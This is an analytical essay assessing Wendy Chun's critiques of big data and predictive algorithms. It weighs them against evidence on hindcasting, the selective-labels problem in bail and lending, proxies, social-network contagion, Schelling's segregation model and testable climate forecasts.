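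As an answer to big data, this is more political than technical. Chun offers no evidence that the videos changed how any agency used its records. They could give an arrest an audience, but not always a friendly one. Marroquin's video had 10,089 views by May 2015, and Chun says in a note that it was arguably the most popular because of an attack on Marroquin. In October 2013 the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, had published an article about her work helping people get health insurance. A hostile stranger had changed the story around her video two and a half years after she spoke. This fits Chun's theory of drama better than her hopeful ending does.

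Immigration enforcement since 2025 has made the risks clearer. In April 2025 the US tax agency agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of immigrants under removal orders. Health officials also passed on records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. This supports Chun's doubts about hiding, since the government could look for people who had never said anything in public. But speaking out was also dangerous. At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that his team had prepared reports on student protesters and that many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel.

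The courts offered some protection, though not consistently. In November 2025 a federal judge halted the tax agency's data sharing because the sharing probably broke tax confidentiality law. Another judge allowed ICE to use addresses and other basic details from Medicaid records starting in January 2026. Such confidentiality laws let people pay taxes or see a doctor without hiding, while limiting what officials may do with the records. This is close to the public rights that Chun wants, but these are also privacy laws, so she separates privacy from public rights too sharply.

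## How do the essays lead to her critique of prediction?

Both essays describe disturbances that strengthen the systems they disturb. In the 2011 article, a crisis seems to interrupt the programmed routine, but people's responses leave the routine in place. In *Big Data as Drama*, Chun makes a similar claim about machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. She writes that crises "feed the algorithm", because surprises help correct such a program.

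The start of the Covid-19 pandemic fits this description. In early 2020 people suddenly bought masks and toilet paper in quantities without precedent in the data behind retailers' forecasting software. The forecasts were wrong, and companies used the new data to correct the software. But a crisis improves a system only if someone records it and the company keeps pursuing the same goal. A court order to shut a system down may also surprise a company, but it doesn't improve the system.

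By 2016 Chun's worry had moved from the decisions that networks demand of users to the predictions that companies and states make about them.

### Testing a model on the past

Engineers usually judge a predictive model by hindcasting, or testing how well it reproduces past data it was not shown. In the Netflix Prize, for example, teams trained their programs on one set of ratings and checked them on a second. Netflix kept two more sets secret, one that teams could be scored on once a day and one that decided the winner, so no team could win by memorising the answers. Netflix took the hidden ratings from each customer's most recent ones, so the programs had to predict forwards in time, although every rating already existed.

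Chun objects that a model can pass such a test just by repeating the past. This does little harm when the predictions are about films. But if a firm that has mostly promoted men wants software to identify promising staff, a model that favours men will match the firm's records well, and a fairer model will look less accurate. Hindcasting can show that a pattern continues in new data, but not whether it should continue.

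This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but not to stop hindcasting, because without it the firm would know even less about what its software does. The same old records can also reveal the problem if someone checks the model's errors separately for women and men.

### Errors that nobody can see

Chun's next objection concerns preemption, which means acting on a prediction to prevent the predicted event. She takes it from the communication scholar Oscar Gandy Jr., whom she cites through the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy. If the police detain a man because a program predicts that he will carry out an attack, and no attack follows, they may have prevented it or he may never have planned one. The records look the same either way, so Gandy concluded that nobody can tell how many false alarms such a system produces. Chun extends the point to health insurance and Netflix, writing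 that in these systems "the proof is that there is no proof". She asks, for example, how many Netflix customers would have ordered a DVD without the recommendation.

This claim is too strong for Netflix, which can run a randomised trial. Suppose it recommends a film to 10,000 randomly chosen members but not to another 10,000. If 600 people in the first group watch the film and 450 in the second, the recommendation produced about 150 viewings. The trial doesn't identify those 150 people, but it shows roughly how many would have watched anyway, which was Chun's question. Learning whether years of recommendations narrow someone's taste would be harder, since few companies would withhold recommendations from a comparison group for that long.

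Insurance is somewhere in between. If an insurer overestimates a customer's risk, her low claims will eventually reveal the mistake, but only if she buys the policy despite the higher price.

Chun's argument applies best to detention. Suppose a program flags 1,000 people as likely attackers and the police detain them all. However long the police wait, they won't learn how many would have attacked. If they instead release 50 at random and 45 of those do nothing, about 90% of the flags were probably false. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, but even 79% would mean that most of the detained people were harmless. But officials who believe the program will not want to release anyone, especially when it predicts something terrible.

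Governments sometimes release whole groups of people for other reasons. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) mentions a Kentucky programme that released all defendants who met certain conditions. Such a programme lets researchers see how people behave when a judge might otherwise have jailed them.

### What researchers can recover

Statisticians call this the "selective labels" problem, because a past decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or label. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If the software recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid, but if it recommended approving someone the officer had refused, there was no loan to check. Testing software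 only on approved borrowers can mislead a lender about everyone else. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that such tests misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to get round the problem. It used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which defendants came before judges more or less by chance and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers took defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they knew how these people had then behaved. They had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would, and then compared the results.

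The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. In a broader simulation, which also required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved, it cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk New York's judges were supposed to consider.

This counts against Chun's claim that there is no proof, because disagreement among judges left usable evidence. But the method doesn't work for a kind of defendant whom every judge jails. It would also fail if all the judges followed the same program, because they would no longer disagree. Chun's argument therefore gets stronger as institutions hand more decisions to a single system.

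Another option is to give judges a program's advice only in randomly chosen cases. D'Amour's article discusses work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues on such trials, which can show whether the advice improves judges' decisions even though the outcomes for jailed people remain unknown. For a program that decides alone, the researchers can calculate only a best and a worst case, and the gap between them grows with the number of people whom judges would jail and the program would release.

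When nobody has run a trial, developers have to fill in the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of doing this, using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants denied bail failed to appear, because nearly all of them were in jail. One method assumed that the defendants who appeared would also have come to court if released, and another assumed that none of them would have. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did, and nobody could check which assumption was right.

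The errors can also grow when a company keeps retraining its model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme example. In a loan version of it, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model approves only the 10% who have a certain trait. All of them repay, so retraining on their records pushes the model's weight on that trait to its maximum. The lender never discovers that the other 90% would have repaid too.

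Valdrighi and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible outcomes for rejected applicants and training the model for the worst case. In their lending experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing everyone's outcome. The method works better when the range is narrower, so the lender still needs some reliable knowledge about the people it turned away.

### Car owners and Hume's habits

Chun also considers whom these predictions harm. In her example, FICO, a company best known for American credit ratings, created a score that estimated how likely patients were to take their medicine regularly. Chun says the score drew on information such as whether someone paid for car insurance, and she warns that it could make poor people pay more for health insurance.

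Chun's details are doubtful. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, whose book she cites in the same part of the essay, say the score was based on how long people had lived at one address or held one job, whether they were married, and whether they owned a car. They say it was meant to tell health providers which patients needed reminders. An insurer might use such a score to charge higher premiums, but Chun does not show that any insurer did.

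Her general point still holds, because car ownership can stand in for income. Suppose 90 of 100 richer customers own a car, but only 50 of 100 poorer ones do. If an insurer charged more to people without a car, 60 people would pay extra, and 50 of them would be from the poorer group, even though the insurer never asked about income. Chun says such proxies bring race, class, gender and sexuality into a decision "in unaccountable ways". Deleting the sensitive categories doesn't solve the problem. Steging and Zbiegień kept race and sex in their bail data because removing them would only have shifted their influence to related details.

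Chun uses David Hume to explain what is new about this. Hume traced causal belief to habit, but he also thought that habit can produce beliefs that experience doesn't support. People correct these beliefs by counting the cases in their past experience. Chun, who reads Hume through the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, thinks big data weakens the connection between habit and experience, because the repeated cases come from many different people. A patient without a car may have taken every pill on time for ten years, but her score still depends on what other people without cars did.

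Correction is still possible, though, because FICO could compare its scores with pharmacy records to see how often they were wrong. But this would correct the score for people without cars as a group, and the patient could still be an exception to an accurate average. Chun allows for some of this when she says habit and correction can now operate on different scales.

### Why do friends gain weight together?

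Predictions that use other people's behaviour work partly because of homophily, which also made Christakis and Fowler's obesity study hard to interpret. Christakis and Fowler report in *The spread of obesity in a large social network over 32 years* that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend became obese, though the confidence interval was wide, from 6% to 123%.

They had two reasons for thinking that obesity spread between friends. First, people who merely lived near each other showed no such effect, which counts against a local cause such as a new fast-food restaurant. Second, when only one person named the other as a friend, obesity seemed to spread only to the person who had named the other, as Scientific American reported. A shared cause should affect both friends.

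In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that this second argument can fail. They simulated a network in which people with a similar hidden trait were more likely to become friends. The trait affected everyone's behaviour, but nobody influenced anyone else. A friend's past behaviour still helped predict a person's present behaviour, and the prediction worked better in one direction than the other. This asymmetry can arise when people named as friends differ systematically in the trait from those who name them, and the trait's effect on behaviour varies across its range.

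The more general problem is that a friend's past weight gives a clue to the friend's hidden traits. Because friends are alike, it also gives a clue to the other person's traits, and these affect that person's weight. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries then cause both to gain weight, so it looks as if one has influenced the other. Without measuring the right traits or making strong assumptions, researchers can't tell influence from shared traits. Shalizi and Thomas did not show that obesity never spreads between friends.

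They treated homophily as a rival explanation to rule out. Chun later asked why people's friends resemble them.

### "Queerying Homophily"

She took up this question in "Queerying Homophily", her chapter of *Pattern Discrimination* (2018), by Apprich, Chun and colleagues. The chapter keeps the 2016 essay's claims that networks sort people into neighbourhoods, use proxies and give more weight to actions than words. It adds a history of homophily and a stronger claim about what predictions do.

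The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word "homophily" in 1954, in a study of friendship in two housing projects. One, which they called Hilltown, housed about 800 Black and white families in western Pennsylvania. They found friendships between people with similar values and between people with different ones, and asked how each kind formed. According to Chun, they analysed only the white residents' friendships in this part of the study, because they had classed all the Black residents as "liberal". Later network scientists often cited the study as though it had shown that people naturally prefer their own kind.

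Chun mainly criticises a 1971 model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the model, two kinds of agents start at random positions on a grid, and any agent with too few neighbours of its own kind moves. The grid usually ends up segregated, even when every agent would be content to live in a minority. Chun objects that no American city began with a random arrangement, because slavery, legal segregation and redlining came first. Schelling himself said he was leaving out organised action and economic causes.

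This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the model to explain how American cities became segregated. But Schelling's model shows only that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, and Chun's history doesn't refute that. She also praises *Parable of the Polygons*, by Vi Hart and Nicky Case, which reduces segregation in the model by adding a preference for some variety among neighbors. The same kind of model can support integration if someone questions its starting assumptions.

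Chun's claim that predictions help create what they predict relies on the Chicago police's "heat list" of people likely to shoot someone or be shot. An evaluation found no reduction in homicides, but people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as similar people to be arrested for a shooting. Chun takes this as evidence that such programs perpetuate the discrimination they detect. It could also mean that detectives looked through the list when they needed a suspect. That would still be a problem for prediction, since the extra arrests would make the list seem more accurate than it was. Chun also suggests that the list may have led to more killings, because people whom the police had contacted feared that neighbours would take them for informers. That fear is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the list led to any deaths.

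### *Discriminating Data*

Chun's book *Discriminating Data* (2021) extends these arguments to search engines, facial recognition and other systems. In his review, *Big Bro*, the media theorist Alexander Galloway identifies the book's four themes as correlation, discrimination, authentication and recognition. Chun's account of correlation develops her earlier complaint about hindcasting. She writes that correlation works by "making the present and future coincide with a highly curated past". The word "curated" adds to the 2016 argument by drawing attention to the people who choose which parts of the past a model learns from.

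The book also traces correlation and linear regression to British eugenicists, above all Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who wanted to control human breeding. This history matters if a modern system is built on their assumption that measured differences between groups are natural and permanent. It doesn't discredit the mathematics, because astronomers were fitting lines to data by least squares decades before Galton, and later researchers used correlations to connect smoking with lung cancer.

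Galloway admires Chun's attention to technical detail but finds a tension in her politics. Chun criticises technology companies both for ignoring differences between people and for sorting people by those differences. She wants a world that lives "with and in difference", and Galloway asks how to tell this good kind of difference from the bad. Her book also describes how companies learned to sell rebellion, as Apple did in its "1984" advertisement, where a woman throws a hammer at Big Brother. If breaking norms is now a marketing strategy, it is an unreliable way to resist those companies. Galloway thinks Chun still relies too much on breaking norms, and he calls her few pages on alternatives a "slim offering".

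### Forecasts that people can defeat

Chun's 2018 chapter in *Pattern Discrimination* offers one of her more practical alternatives. She borrows the forecaster Nate Silver's term "self-canceling" for predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Her example is climate models, which show people a future they can reject. If a forecast of severe warming leads governments to cut emissions, and the warming doesn't come, the forecast has served its purpose.

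Acting to prevent what a climate model forecasts is also preemption, so Chun needs to explain why it is better than detaining a suspect. One reason is that people can debate a climate forecast in public and then change the conditions that would make it come true. A police prediction usually leads officials to act against the person it names, who may not know about the prediction.

Climate forecasts also remain testable after people have acted on them. They give the warming expected for a given amount of greenhouse gas, so scientists can put the actual amount into an old model and compare the result with the temperature record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did roughly this in 2020 with 17 past projections and found that 14 were consistent with what had happened. They tested the projections against the past, but the test didn't require the future to repeat the past, because climate models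 use physical laws as well as old records.

No comparable laws describe who will miss a court date, but officials can still use predictions about it to help people. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21%. The recipients had summonses for minor offences, so the result may not apply to serious crimes. But the trial had a comparison group, and officials didn't have to jail anyone to keep the prediction from coming true.
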